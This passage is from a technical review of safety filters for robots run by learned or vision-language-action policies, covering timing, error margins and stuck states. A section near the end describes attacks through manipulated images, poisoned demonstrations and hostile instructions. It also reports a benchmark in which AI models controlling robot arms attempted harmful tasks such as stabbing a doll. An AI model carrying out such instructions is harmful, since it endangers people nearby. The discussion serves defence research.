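The slow model can also run alongside the fast filter and adjust a number that the filter reads. In *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Chen and Chandra (2026) built such a system, AlphaAdj, for wheeled robots. The filter runs at 60 Hz. Every fifth step, or 12 times a second, the software sends a camera image to a vision-language model, which rates from 0 to 1 how strongly the robot should yield to what is visible. The filter uses the last valid rating until a new one arrives.

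The software runs the network once and reads the probability of each of the ten digits, because generating a written answer would take too long. The score is the average of the digits, weighted by their probabilities. Over 280 queries, the mean round trip was 0.158 seconds, or about nine control steps.

The score sets the CBF gain, up to a limit that depends only on the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle. At the top speed of 0.5 m/s, with at least 1.5 m of clearance, this limit is 0.30 per second. The model's score for a cardboard box (0.357) then gives a gain of 0.22, and its score for a person (0.513) gives 0.14. A late or wrong score can make the robot needlessly cautious or fail to add caution, but it can't raise the gain above the limit.

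In simulation, a robot using AlphaAdj kept 1.55 m from a person and 1.14 m from a harmless object of the same modelled size in the same place. Three controllers that didn't use images treated the two identically. AlphaAdj's path around the object was only 1.4% longer than the path with the geometric limit alone. When a person walked across the robot's path at 0.7 to 0.9 m/s, the robot collided with the person under the geometric limit alone, while AlphaAdj avoided collisions at speeds up to 0.85 m/s. AlphaAdj doesn't predict the person's motion, so it relies on the extra clearance.

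Chen and Chandra used a small local model because frontier models are still too slow for their system, but this lowered the quality of the scores. On five matched pairs of images, the small model scored the person 0.14 higher than the object on average, while GPT-5.6 scored the person 0.80 higher.

Evaluating many candidates in parallel on a graphics card raises the number of checks per second, but each result still takes at least one pass through the network. Black and colleagues timed bidirectional decoding, which generates a batch of action chunks and keeps one that continues the current motion well. With a batch size of 16, it took 2.3 times as long as their own method. Parallel checking therefore suits the planner better than the last step before commands reach the motors.

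### Replacing the solver with a formula

A QP solver searches for the nearest permitted command and may take a different amount of time in each cycle. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, avoid most of these searches. Write the CBF conditions as $Au \ge b$, with one row per constraint, and let $I$ be the set of active constraints, those that the answer meets with equality. If the software knows $I$, the answer is a formula:

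$$\lambda = (A_I A_I^{\top})^{-1}(b_I - A_I u_{\text{prop}}), \qquad u = u_{\text{prop}} + A_I^{\top}\lambda .$$

By the KKT conditions, $I$ was the right set if no entry of $\lambda$ is negative and $u$ meets all the other constraints.

Suppose the hand is 10 cm from each of two perpendicular walls and the gain is 2, so the hand may approach each wall at up to 0.2 m/s. The policy commands 1 m/s towards the first wall and 0.1 m/s towards the second. If the software assumes that only the first constraint is active, the formula gives $\lambda = 0.8$, which reduces the speed towards the first wall to 0.2 m/s. The speed towards the second wall is already within the limit, so the assumption was correct.

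The active set rarely changes from one cycle to the next, so the software tries the previous set first and calls the solver only if that fails. In a simulation of three quadrotors with 72 constraints, it called the solver in 112 of 2,000 cycles and ran 6.74 times faster on average than when it called the solver in every cycle.

This speeds up the average cycle but not the slowest, which now includes a failed test as well as the solver. The active set also tends to change when the robot meets a new obstacle, when a delay is risky. To limit the worst case, the software can try every possible set instead of calling a solver. Mestres and colleagues do this for an aircraft with two control inputs, where at most two constraints can be active. Agarwal and Raghunathan's five constraints have only 32 possible sets, but Wilkinson and colleagues' 679 surface points have 230,181 possible pairs alone.

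*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to reduce the filter to clipping values for linear systems with linear limits, and how to certify in advance that a permitted command exists everywhere in a region. Joint limits fit this linear form more easily than obstacles do.

A formula saves little time on an arm whose QP takes 2 ms of a 50 ms cycle. It is more useful when a loop has to run at 1 kHz or when engineers have to prove that every cycle finishes in time.

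### A slow planner above a fast filter

A safe planner and a safe controller can be unsafe together because the arm drifts from the plan between the planner's updates. *Multi-Rate Control Design Leveraging Control Barrier Functions and Model Predictive Control Policies* (2020) gives conditions under which a slow planner and a faster CBF controller keep meeting the constraints. *Unified Multi-Rate Control* (2020) proves a bound on the gap between the planned and actual states during each planning period. For example, if the controller keeps the hand within 3 cm of the plan, the planner can keep the hand in the permitted region by planning at least 3 cm inside its boundary.

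The motors also have to be strong enough to follow each new plan, so *Multi-rate Control Design under Input Constraints via Fixed-Time Barrier Functions* (Garg, Cosner and colleagues, 2021) limits how fast the planner may change its reference trajectory.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested a two-stage design on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The software turns each lidar scan into a map and solves Poisson's equation for $h$, as in Wilkinson and colleagues' filter. A predictive filter then optimises a short sequence of velocities, and a CBF filter running at a higher rate corrects the first velocity. The CBF filter also accounts for how fast $h$ is changing on its own and adds a margin for tracking error.

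Yamaguchi and colleagues rolled a football at the robot ten times with each of three filters. At 1.0 m/s, the robot avoided the ball every time. With the predictive filter alone, it sidestepped efficiently but left little clearance. With the CBF filter alone, it left more clearance but tended to back straight away from the ball. At 1.25 m/s, the robot had collisions with each of these filters, but it avoided the ball in all ten trials with the two-stage filter. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the predictive filter ran too slowly for the faster ball, and that the CBF filter made the robot back away until the ball caught up with it.

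Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The result still supports dividing the work between the two stages, because each stage failed in the way expected from its design. The paper doesn't report the rate of either stage, so an engineer can't use the experiment to work out how fast the second one has to be. The lidar's 15 Hz scan rate limits both stages, since the faster ball rolls 8 cm between scans.

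### Timing inside an action chunk

A VLA that outputs 50 actions at a time for a 50 Hz controller produces one second of motion. If the software checks all 50 actions only once, before the robot starts executing them, the last action runs about a second after the check, and a person can walk 1.6 m in that time. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore argue for enforcing safety on individual actions, and Agarwal and Raghunathan filter each command against the arm's measured state just before the arm executes it.

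The later actions in a chunk depend on the arm having executed the earlier ones. Suppose a chunk moves the hand 10 cm to the right in small steps and then lowers it onto a cup. If the filter blocks the last 4 cm of the move to the right, the remaining actions lower the hand 4 cm to the left of the cup. The next image may then show a situation that was not in the policy's training data.

One solution is to change only the robot's speed along its path. The filter in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) turns each chunk into a smooth path, checks it at a high rate, and keeps the robot on it, so the policy sees familiar positions. However, the robot can only wait for an obstacle to move, and can't go around it until the policy produces another chunk.

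Another solution corrects the chunk while the policy is still generating it. In *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026), an optimiser finds the smallest change that makes every position in the chunk safe. The policy receives the corrected chunk at its next refinement step, so it can adapt the remaining actions to the detour. The image used for the correction can become outdated as the robot moves, so the robot still needs a safety check at each control step. That check should have less to correct because the chunk already avoids known hazards.

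Switching between chunks raises another timing problem. By the time a new chunk is ready, the robot has executed several more actions from the old one, and the new chunk may follow a different route around an obstacle. Switching to it abruptly makes the robot jerk, and averaging the two routes may steer the robot into the obstacle.

Black and colleagues' real-time chunking makes each new chunk of actions continue the old one. If the delay is six steps, the robot will execute six more actions from the old chunk before the new one is ready, so the software fixes the new chunk's first six actions to match them. Later actions can depart increasingly from the old chunk, and the last ones are unconstrained. In 480 episodes on six tasks, adding 200 ms of delay did not reduce the method's speed or success. A robot that paused for each inference became steadily less productive as the delay grew. With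 100 or 200 ms of added delay, averaging overlapping chunks instead made the arms oscillate so much that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

However, *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) notes that a continuous stream of actions doesn't guarantee fast reactions. With 200 ms of added delay, Black and colleagues' robot commits to 16 steps, or 0.32 seconds, during which a person can walk half a metre. A filter has to check those fixed actions too. If the filter changes one, the new chunk no longer starts where the arm is, and the software should discard or regenerate that chunk.

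### Expiry times and watchdogs

A filter that runs on time can still enforce an outdated constraint. Each constraint therefore needs an expiry time and a timestamp recording when the sensor captured the data. A reasonable expiry time is the margin divided by the hazard's maximum approach speed. With a 10 cm margin and a hand that moves at up to 0.5 m/s, the hand's position expires after 0.2 seconds. A laptop's position can stay valid much longer while nobody is within reach.

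An expired constraint should make the robot more cautious. If the software deletes the column over the laptop, the cup can enter that space just when the information about it is worst. The software can instead enlarge the forbidden region by the hazard's top speed times the age of the data, or slow the arm as in the separation example.

AlphaAdj's caution scores expire after 1.8 seconds, after which the geometric limit alone sets the gain. This makes the robot less cautious near a person, because the score could only lower the gain, though Chen and Chandra describe the expiry as a safeguard. In the example above, the gain would rise from 0.14 to 0.30. Keeping the lowest permitted gain until a new score arrives would be safer, but the robot would move more slowly whenever the connection failed. The 1.8 seconds start when the score arrives, and by then the image it is based on is already 0.158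 seconds old on average.

Because expiry times don't help if the filter itself crashes, engineers also use a watchdog, a timer in the low-level controller that every valid command resets. If the timer runs out, the controller starts the fallback. For a filter that sends a command every 22 ms, the limit could be 50 ms, which tolerates one missing command but not two. An arm at 1 m/s moves up to 5 cm in that time, so the reaction time in the separation formula should include the 50 ms. The watchdog is especially important for velocity commands, because repeating the last velocity keeps the arm moving, whereas repeating the last position lets it come to rest.

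The watchdog should also check the timestamp of the sensor data behind each command. Otherwise, a filter whose camera has frozen could keep resetting the timer 45 times a second while steering the arm based on an outdated image.

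## When the learned constraint is wrong or attacked

Let $\hat h$ be the learned constraint function and $h$ the true one. Hard enforcement guarantees only $\hat h \ge 0$, while safety requires $h \ge 0$. Where $\hat h$ is positive and $h$ is negative, a safety filter can let a robot carry water over a laptop even if the filter runs on time with fresh sensor data. A faster loop or a better solver does not prevent this kind of error, called a false-safe error.

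### Four kinds of error

| Error | Example with the cup | Effect of a larger margin |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | Nobody taught the robot to keep water away from a phone | None, because there is no boundary to move |
| Boundary in the wrong place | The learned clearance is 15 cm and the true one is 20 cm | Corrects the error if the margin is at least 5 cm |
| Object perceived wrongly | The vision software places the laptop 3 cm too far left, or labels it as a tray | Covers the 3 cm but not the wrong label |
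| Use outside the training data | The clearance comes from half-full cups, and the robot now carries a full bucket | Unknown, because nobody has measured the error there |

A missing constraint is hard to notice beforehand because every test of the existing constraints can still pass. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, describe a seven-joint arm that had learned part of a shelf's shape from two demonstrations. The arm planned a path around the shelf and bumped into a box that no constraint covered. After the contact sensor detected the collision, the software found that no single box-shaped region could explain all the data, so it added a second region and replanned. Discovering a missing constraint by violating it may be acceptable with a cardboard box, but not with a laptop and a full cup.

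A filter can itself push the robot outside the training data. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) trained a safety value for a simulated car on recordings of its task policy. Once the filter started overriding that policy, the car was likely to reach states that were rare in the recordings, and Huriot et al. observed errors in the learned value. Testing the filter on recordings of the unfiltered policy can therefore underestimate its errors in use.

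### Turning an error bound into a margin

Only overestimates of $h$ are dangerous. If $\hat h$ exceeds $h$ by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere the robot may go, then enforcing $\hat h \ge \varepsilon$ is enough, because

$$h(x) \ge \hat h(x) - \varepsilon \ge 0 .$$

The safety margin has to cover the sum of the worst-case errors from each source. If the learned clearance may be 4.5 cm too small, the laptop's measured position off by 2 cm, and the arm 1 cm off its path, the margin has to be 7.5 cm.

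The margin also has to be in the right units, because the same value of $\hat h$ can correspond to different distances. With the column function used earlier, requiring $\hat h \ge 0.5$ keeps the cup 4.5 cm outside a column with a half-width of 20 cm, but 9 cm outside one with a half-width of 40 cm.

A planner that tests states one by one needs only accurate values of $\hat h$. A CBF also uses the gradient $\nabla \hat h$ to calculate how fast a command will change $\hat h$, and a small error in value can hide a large error in slope. Suppose $h$ is the true distance to the boundary in centimetres, and the learned function has a slight ripple:

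$$\hat h = h + 0.5 \sin(4h).$$

The value of $\hat h$ is never wrong by more than 0.5 cm, but its slope, $1 + 2\cos(4h)$, varies between −1 and 3. At $h = 0.79$ cm, the value is correct but the slope is −1, so moving towards the laptop appears to increase $\hat h$ and the filter permits any approach speed. With the correct slope and a gain of 2 per second, the limit would be 1.6 cm/s. A real controller holds each command for a full cycle. If the policy commands 1 m/s and the filter runs at 45 Hz, the hand therefore moves 2.2 cm before the next update and ends 1.4 cm past the boundary. A filter that ran continuously would start limiting the speed after a few millimetres, where the slope turns positive again.

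If the error in the gradient is at most $\varepsilon_g$, the filter can allow for it with the condition

$$\nabla \hat h \cdot \dot x - \varepsilon_g \lVert \dot x \rVert \ge -\alpha(\hat h - \varepsilon).$$

Suppose $\hat h$ is 10 cm, the margin is 2 cm, the gain is 2, the learned slope is 1 and its error is at most 0.2. The permitted approach speed is then 13.3 cm/s, compared with 20 cm/s if the value and slope had no error. If the slope error could be as large as 1, backing away would no longer be guaranteed to increase $h$. A classifier's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a CBF can use it, because accuracy measures only how often the sign is correct.

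### Constraints that include their own uncertainty

The size of the error usually varies between states, so a fixed margin is too small at some and needlessly large at others. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) represents the constraint as a Gaussian process, a model of an unknown function that gives a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ at every state $x$. The standard deviation grows with distance from the data.

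The Gaussian process's training data come from the KKT conditions. For each time step of a demonstration, a linear program checks whether the motion could have been optimal there without the unknown constraint. If it couldn't, the constraint must have been at its limit, so $h = 0$. Further optimisation problems then find the direction of the constraint's gradient, and the software keeps the point only if every solution gives the same direction. The Gaussian process learns from both the zeros and the gradients.

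A simple way to use the result is to call a state safe only if

$$\mu(x) - \tau\sigma(x) \ge 0,$$

where $\tau$ sets how many standard deviations of margin to keep. The table gives the percentages of states that the model wrongly called safe or unsafe in three simulated tests.

| Test | Wrongly called | $\tau = 0$ | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 2$ | $\tau = 2.33$ | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
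| Car on hilly terrain | Safe | 1.741% | 0.319% | 0.071% | 0.042% | 15.555% |
| | Unsafe | 0.424% | 58.761% | 64.807% | 66.305% | 0% |
| Quadrotor near a tree | Safe | 0.593% | 0.057% | 0.004% | 0% | 23.427% |
| | Unsafe | 0.729% | 11.108% | 31.412% | 37.773% | 0% |
| Three-joint arm | Safe | 1.403% | 0.163% | 0.012% | 0.003% | 15.029% |
| | Unsafe | 0.658% | 57.294% | 70.644% | 73.490% | 0.151% |

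For the car, the largest margin cut false-safe errors by a factor of about 40, but it also closed off two thirds of the map. Most of that area was lost with the first standard deviation of margin. The wrongly forbidden states are mainly far from any demonstration, where the model has no evidence about whether they are safe.

The neural network learned from the same data. In the car test, its output was close to zero at most of the known boundary points, but its gradients were wrong. Without correct gradients, a function can equal zero at the boundary points and still not show which side is forbidden.

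The planner of Chou and colleagues uses a stricter test, a chance constraint on the whole trajectory. Each time the search tree gains a new state, the planner calculates the probability that every state from the start to the new one is safe, and drops the new state if that probability is below a set level such as 90%. Testing each state separately would be looser, because small risks add up along the trajectory. The joint calculation also takes into account that neighbouring states are usually safe or unsafe together. All the plans in the car and quadrotor examples satisfied the true constraint, but there were only eleven, and planning took 90 seconds to three minutes.

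The 90% figure assumes that the true constraint is a typical sample from the chosen Gaussian process, that the demonstrations are exactly locally optimal, and that the software is given the cost function and the robot's dynamics. The Gaussian process also assumes that the constraint is smooth, so it suits a hill better than the corner of a shelf. On a test with two box-shaped obstacles, it wrongly classified 3.2% of states as safe, while an older method that was given the obstacles' box shape made no errors.

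### Planning against many possible constraints

Demonstrations are often consistent with several constraints. In their 2020 paper, Chou and colleagues keep all of them. They assume that the forbidden region consists of boxes and look for the largest range of box dimensions in which every choice satisfies the KKT conditions. The software stores that range, removes it from the search and repeats until no such range remains. They prove that this finds every box-shaped constraint consistent with the data. If these constraints were all equally likely beforehand, they remain equally likely afterwards, and the robot uses this distribution as its belief.

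Suppose the far edge of a forbidden region lies between 10 and 50 cm from a reference line, with every position equally likely. A path 40 cm from the line has a 75% chance of being safe, and one at 50 cm is certain to be safe. If a sensor then finds that a point 30 cm from the line is forbidden, the edge must lie between 30 and 50 cm, and the 40 cm path's chance of being safe drops to 50%. The planner can require a minimum probability of safety, look for the safest path, or minimise the cost divided by the probability of safety. It updates its belief about the edge and replans as the robot gathers data.

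In one test, a quadrotor had to fly around an uncertain obstacle with a payload of uncertain weight, after a single demonstration. The tested planner averaged 0.54 violations per flight, compared with 1.30 for a planner that sampled possible constraints and enforced as many as it could, and 9.10 for one that avoided only states known to be forbidden. Each trial drew its true constraint from the belief itself, so the results don't cover forbidden regions that aren't made of boxes.

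The cautious alternative is to require safety under every possible constraint. In a maze test, this required a control effort of 6.29, compared with 1.28 when the planner used its belief about the constraints. The quadrotor in that test had a sensor that could detect obstacles two metres away, and extra constraints kept it from flying into a position where a collision was unavoidable. A robot without such a sensor would learn about some constraints only by violating them.

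### Calibrating a margin from measured errors

Conformal prediction gets a bound from test errors without assuming they are normally distributed. An engineer measures how much $\hat h$ exceeds $h$ in 99 cases that the model didn't train on, and sorts the errors by size. If a new case is of the same kind, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99. If that 95th error is 3 cm, the filter should enforce $\hat h \ge 3$ cm.

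The bound is the $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$-th smallest of $n$ calibration errors, where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of a miss. A 95% bound needs at least 19 errors, and a 99% bound needs at least 99. The 95% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 errors, the true coverage is between 91% and 98% for nine sets out of ten.

Old and new cases are "of the same kind" if reordering them does not change their joint probability, a property statisticians call exchangeability. The states along a trajectory are not exchangeable, because each depends on the previous one. Data from a new kitchen with different lighting is not exchangeable with the old data either. Exchangeability also fails if the engineer calibrates on random candidate actions but the robot executes the ones its planner selects, because the planner tends to pick actions whose safety the model overestimates.

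A 95% error bound for one step doesn't give 95% coverage of a whole trajectory, even if the steps are exchangeable. Over 15 independent steps, it fails at least once 54% of the time. To cover a whole run, an engineer can record the largest error in each of 99 complete runs and use the 95th smallest of those maxima as the margin. This margin covers every step of one new run with 95% probability, as long as the robot produces that run in the same way as the others. If the margin changes the robot's behaviour, the engineer should collect the runs again with it in place.

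### Conformal bounds in model predictive control

Another option is to divide the allowed chance of error across the steps of a plan. In *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) allow a 10% chance that the error exceeds its bound during a 15-step plan, or 0.67% per step. An ordinary conformal bound at that level requires at least 149 errors measured on calibration data. Their bound applies to a learned model of the robot's motion rather than a learned constraint, but an error in the predicted state can cause the same violations.

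Their planner uses system level synthesis, which optimises a planned trajectory together with the feedback corrections the robot will make along it. This gives a tube around the plan that contains every state the robot could reach if the model errors stay within their bounds. In simplified form, the planned states $z_k$ must satisfy

$$h(z_k) \ge \sum_{j<k} \lVert \nabla h(z_k)\,\Phi_{k,j} \rVert,$$

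where $\Phi_{k,j}$ describes how much of an error from step $j$ remains at step $k$. For example, if an error of up to 2 cm enters at each of three steps and feedback halves it at every later step, the tube extends 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 cm. Without feedback it would extend 6 cm.

Srinivasan and colleagues adapt the bound to unfamiliar states by giving nearby calibration points more weight. If the weight halves with each unit of distance, a point three units away counts for one eighth. If all 99 points are that far away, their total weight is 12.4. The new case has a weight of 1, which is 7.5% of the combined weight. Because this exceeds the 5% allowance, there is no finite 95% bound, and the planner cannot show that any motion is safe. Where a finite bound exists, its guarantee weakens with distance from the data and assumes that the errors change gradually, which might not hold on a patch of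 ice.

Replanning also weakens the guarantee, because each new solution adds another chance of a miss. At 0.67% per solution, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to zero after 150 solutions. A robot that replans every 127 ms, the computing time in the car test, reaches that number in 19 seconds. The true risk may be far smaller, but the theorem no longer bounds it.

All the experiments were simulations. In one, a quadcopter had to avoid a spherical obstacle, and its training data did not cover a 20 cm shell around the sphere. It succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 4 of 10 for a planner without the bounds, but with so few runs, chance could produce that difference. When a car started outside its training data, its first prediction errors exceeded the calculated bounds. The errors fell within them as the software added new measurements, so the protection was weakest at the start.

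*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) applies the same approach to states that a network learns from camera images. It tightens the learned safety constraints by the tube's width and keeps the tube inside the calibrated region. The guarantee still covers only the learned constraints, so an approved tube can contain a hazard they omit.

### Margins that adapt during operation

Adaptive conformal filtering, the method of Huriot and colleagues, adjusts its margin while the robot moves. The filter predicts how safe the policy's next command will be, and compares the prediction with a new estimate after the next camera image arrives. It stores the size of every overestimate, and uses the $(1-\alpha_t)$ quantile of the stored errors as its margin. After each step,

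$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{miss}_t),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which widens the margin, and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01. Four good steps therefore offset one miss, and the long-run miss rate settles at 20%.

This works even when the environment changes, but it only guarantees the average miss rate. If $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.2, the miss rate over the first $T$ steps can differ from 20% by up to $17/T$, so it could be as high as 37% over the first 100 steps, or five seconds at 20 steps a second. The filter also compares one learned estimate with another, so if the network fails to detect the danger of water over a laptop, the two estimates agree and the margin shrinks while the cup is above the keyboard.

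In a simulated driving task of 1,000 steps, a car with no filter spent an average of 287 steps in states the network rated unsafe. A filter with a fixed threshold cut this to 140, and the adaptive filter cut it to between 20 and 54, depending on $\alpha$. But goals reached per run fell from 5.92 with no filter to 1.16 with the fixed threshold and between 0.80 and 1.32 with the adaptive filter. Huriot and colleagues consider this trade-off favourable because the adaptive filter did about as well on the task as the fixed one, although the car reached fewer than a quarter of the goals it reached with no filter.

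### Deliberate interference

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* divides attacks by whether they happen during training or while the model runs. Both kinds can cause the errors described above. A manipulated image makes the robot misperceive an object, poisoned demonstrations move or remove a boundary, and a hostile instruction can change which rule a language model generates. A system that turns free-form sentences into constraints is particularly exposed to hostile instructions, because anyone who can speak to it can influence its rules.

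Conformal calibration doesn't protect against an attacker, because an attacker doesn't pick cases at random. A worst-case bound covers both accidental and deliberate changes to the input. If changing the input by $r$ can change $\hat h$ by at most $Lr$, a margin of $Lr$ is enough for any change up to that size. For a large vision network, however, the smallest provable $L$ is often too large to be useful, and an attacker may make changes larger than $r$.

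Hostile instructions have been tested on physical robots. On 18 September 2026, Robocurve, a company that builds robot benchmarks, published RoboHarm, in which three models controlled a pair of robot arms. The tasks were stabbing a baby doll, heating a compressed-air can on a burner, putting a screwdriver in a toaster, placing a power bank in water, and combining containers labelled bleach and ammonia. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports these results from 100 trials per model:

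| Model | Refused on safety grounds | Attempted | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 20 | 80 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 2 | 97 | 60 |
| MolmoAct2 (Ai2) | 0 | 71 | 6 |

The 97% in the headline matches Astra alone, and the rate across all three models was 83%. Robocurve made plain requests and did not try to trick the models. Fable refused every request to stab the doll and no other request. That task was the only one to name a violent act and the only one with a human-like target, so the test can't show which of these caused the refusals. MolmoAct2's low completion rate reflects limited ability, and Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* notes that the model has no language-based way to refuse. The benchmark used only one wording per task.

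An earlier study from Carnegie Mellon University and King's College London found a similar weakness in language models that control robots (The Robot Report, *Popular AI models aren’t ready to safely run robots, say CMU researchers*, 2025). "Every model failed our tests," said co-author Andrew Hundt (IMPO, *Popular AI Models Aren’t Ready to Safely Power Robots*).

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues) introduces ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark that tests whether models understand, for example, that a child should not be given hot coffee. A model could score well on these questions and still follow a harmful instruction, because recognizing danger is a separate ability from refusing to cause it.

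### Defences and what they leave exposed

Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, argues that refusals are a weak safety boundary and that the machine itself needs limits. One way to build them in is to combine a fixed constraint with the learned one:

$$h(x) = \min\bigl(h_{\text{fixed}}(x),\ h_{\text{learned}}(x)\bigr).$$

One defence is to let learning tighten the limits but never loosen them beyond the fixed ones. If the fixed speed limit is 0.5 m/s, a poisoned model can lower it to 0.2 m/s but can't raise it to 1 m/s. This is probably the most valuable defence because it works whatever the cause of the error, but it protects only what the fixed limits cover. Caps on speed and force would do little to stop a robot from gently lowering a power bank into water. Collision filters may not help either. Park and colleagues' filter, for example, exempts the object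 that the policy is about to approach, which in the toaster task could be the toaster. An attacker can also tighten the learned limits until the robot can't do anything useful.

To guard against perception errors, the software can calculate $h$ separately from a camera and from a depth or touch sensor, and enforce the lower value. An attacker who manipulates the camera image then has to fool the other sensor too. But a depth sensor can detect an object without identifying it as a laptop, and a touch sensor detects a collision only after it has begun. A second sensor also adds false alarms, so if each one stops the robot needlessly in 2% of checks, and the errors are independent, the pair does so in about 4%.

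Authentication protects constraints on their way to the controller. The program that generates a rule attaches a digital signature, and the filter rejects any rule without a valid one. The signature should also cover a timestamp, so that nobody can resend an old rule after the scene has changed. This stops an outsider from replacing or deleting a constraint, but it doesn't check whether the constraint is correct. If a hostile instruction misleads the language model, or an authorised person supplies poisoned demonstrations, the filter receives a bad rule with a valid signature. Requiring a person to approve any change that loosens a limit would catch some of these bad rules, but it would also slow legitimate corrections.

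Defences that make a robot more cautious can also block useful work, such as bandaging an arm, which requires pressing on it. Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, added safeguards to vision-language models that generate forceful robot motions. The safeguards reduced both harmful and helpful contact with people's bodies.

A small increase in the margin can also make a task impossible. Suppose a robot's hand and the cup it holds are 12 cm wide together and have to pass through a 30 cm gap between a laptop and a wall, which leaves 9 cm on each side. The robot can get through with a margin of 5 or 8 cm, but not 10 cm, and if there is no other route, it can't do the task.

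## When no permitted action remains

A robot that can't fit through a gap can usually wait in front of it, but sometimes waiting also breaks a hard constraint, or the software runs out of time before it finds a permitted command. The ideal filter described by Hsu and colleagues is guaranteed to give a safe command only in states where one exists, so engineers have to design the response to other states separately.

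### How the options run out

| Cause | Example | Does a safe action exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning removes every candidate | All 20 sampled trajectories cross the laptop | Often, but the planner did not generate it |
| Two hard constraints conflict | A person approaches from one side and a shelf blocks the other | Not under the current constraints |
| The motors are too weak | An arm at 0.6 m/s has 7.5 cm to stop, which takes 2.4 m/s², but can brake at only 2 m/s² | No |
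| The solver misses its deadline | The QP needs 60 ms in a 50 ms cycle | Usually, but the software has not found it |

More samples or a faster solver help only where a safe action exists.

To see how a conflict arises, suppose the robot's hand is between a person and a shelf. The person is 15 cm away and approaching at 0.5 m/s, and the shelf is 5 cm away on the other side. Let $v$ be the hand's speed away from the person, which is also its speed towards the shelf. With a gain of 2 per second, the two CBF conditions are

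$$v - 0.5 \ge -2 \times 0.15 \;\Rightarrow\; v \ge 0.2, \qquad -v \ge -2 \times 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; v \le 0.1 .$$

No speed satisfies both, although the arm could easily meet either one alone. Two constraints can each have a valid safe set and still have no safe set in common, so engineers have to check them together. Lifting the hand doesn't help in this cycle if both boundaries are flat and vertical, because the conditions then restrict only the horizontal speed. A planner that looked a second ahead might have raised the hand above the shelf in time.

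### Relaxing limits in order of priority

One response is to rank the hard constraints and relax the lowest-ranked first. A faster task still can't justify breaking any of them, but protecting the person can justify breaking the limit that protects the shelf. The software solves the problem in stages:

1. It finds the smallest possible violation of the person's limit, which is zero, because 0.2 m/s satisfies it.
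2. It keeps that violation at zero and finds the smallest violation of the shelf's limit, which is 0.1 m/s.
3. It holds both results fixed and picks the remaining command closest to the one the policy proposed. Here only 0.2 m/s remains.

Weighted slack variables can give the same answer as a strict ranking, but several lower-weighted limits can together outweigh a more important one. Suppose the person's limit has a weight of 2 and three other limits, each with a weight of 1, cap the speed at 0.1 m/s. Raising the speed to 0.2 m/s reduces the penalty on the person's limit by 0.2 but adds 0.3 in penalties on the others, so the robot stays at 0.1 m/s and the person gets too close. A strict ranking prevents this, but it can require up to one optimisation per rank in every cycle.

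The ranking should reflect the harm each limit prevents, whether the limit is learned or handwritten. A learned limit that keeps hot coffee away from a child should outrank a handwritten one that protects a shelf from scratches. The ranking should exclude the maximum motor torque because software can't relax it.

Relaxing a limit may gain very little time. At 0.2 m/s the hand reaches the shelf in a quarter of a second, and by then the person is only 7.5 cm away. The software should use that time to make the arm less stiff, so that any contact stays within the force limits.

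### A stored motion, a stop and a call for help

If the solver misses its deadline, the robot has no time to relax constraints, but it can perform a stop that the software verified in the previous cycle, as with a predictive safety filter. Late solutions then make the arm stop more often, but it still has a checked motion to follow.

The stored stop is safe only if it allows for anything that may move before the arm comes to rest. Suppose an arm moves at 0.5 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², so it needs 0.25 seconds to stop. In every 0.1-second cycle, the software checks the next 0.1 seconds of motion and a complete stop after it. Checking takes up to 0.1 seconds, the new motion another 0.1 and the stop 0.25, so the arm may come to rest 0.45 seconds after the last image the check used. A person's hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels 22.5 cm in that time, so the check has to treat all the space the hand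 could reach as occupied. The low-level controller should hold the stored stop so that a watchdog can start it even if the planner's computer crashes. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter passes on the unfiltered command when its QP has no solution, which removes the protection when the constraints are tightest.

Machine builders distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts motor power immediately. A category 1 stop brakes under control and then cuts the power, while a category 2 stop leaves the power on so the motors can hold the arm still. The stored motion is a category 1 or 2 stop. A category 0 stop may take the arm off the verified path, because each joint slows at its own rate.

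Asking a person for help takes seconds or minutes, so the robot must first reach a state in which it can wait. The request is most useful when it lists the constraints blocking the robot. The software can find them by removing one constraint at a time and checking whether a solution appears. The person might then move the laptop or waive a learned preference, but should not be able to waive a limit that protects people. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), prohibits operators and the machine itself from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to hazardous situations.

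### Safe but stuck

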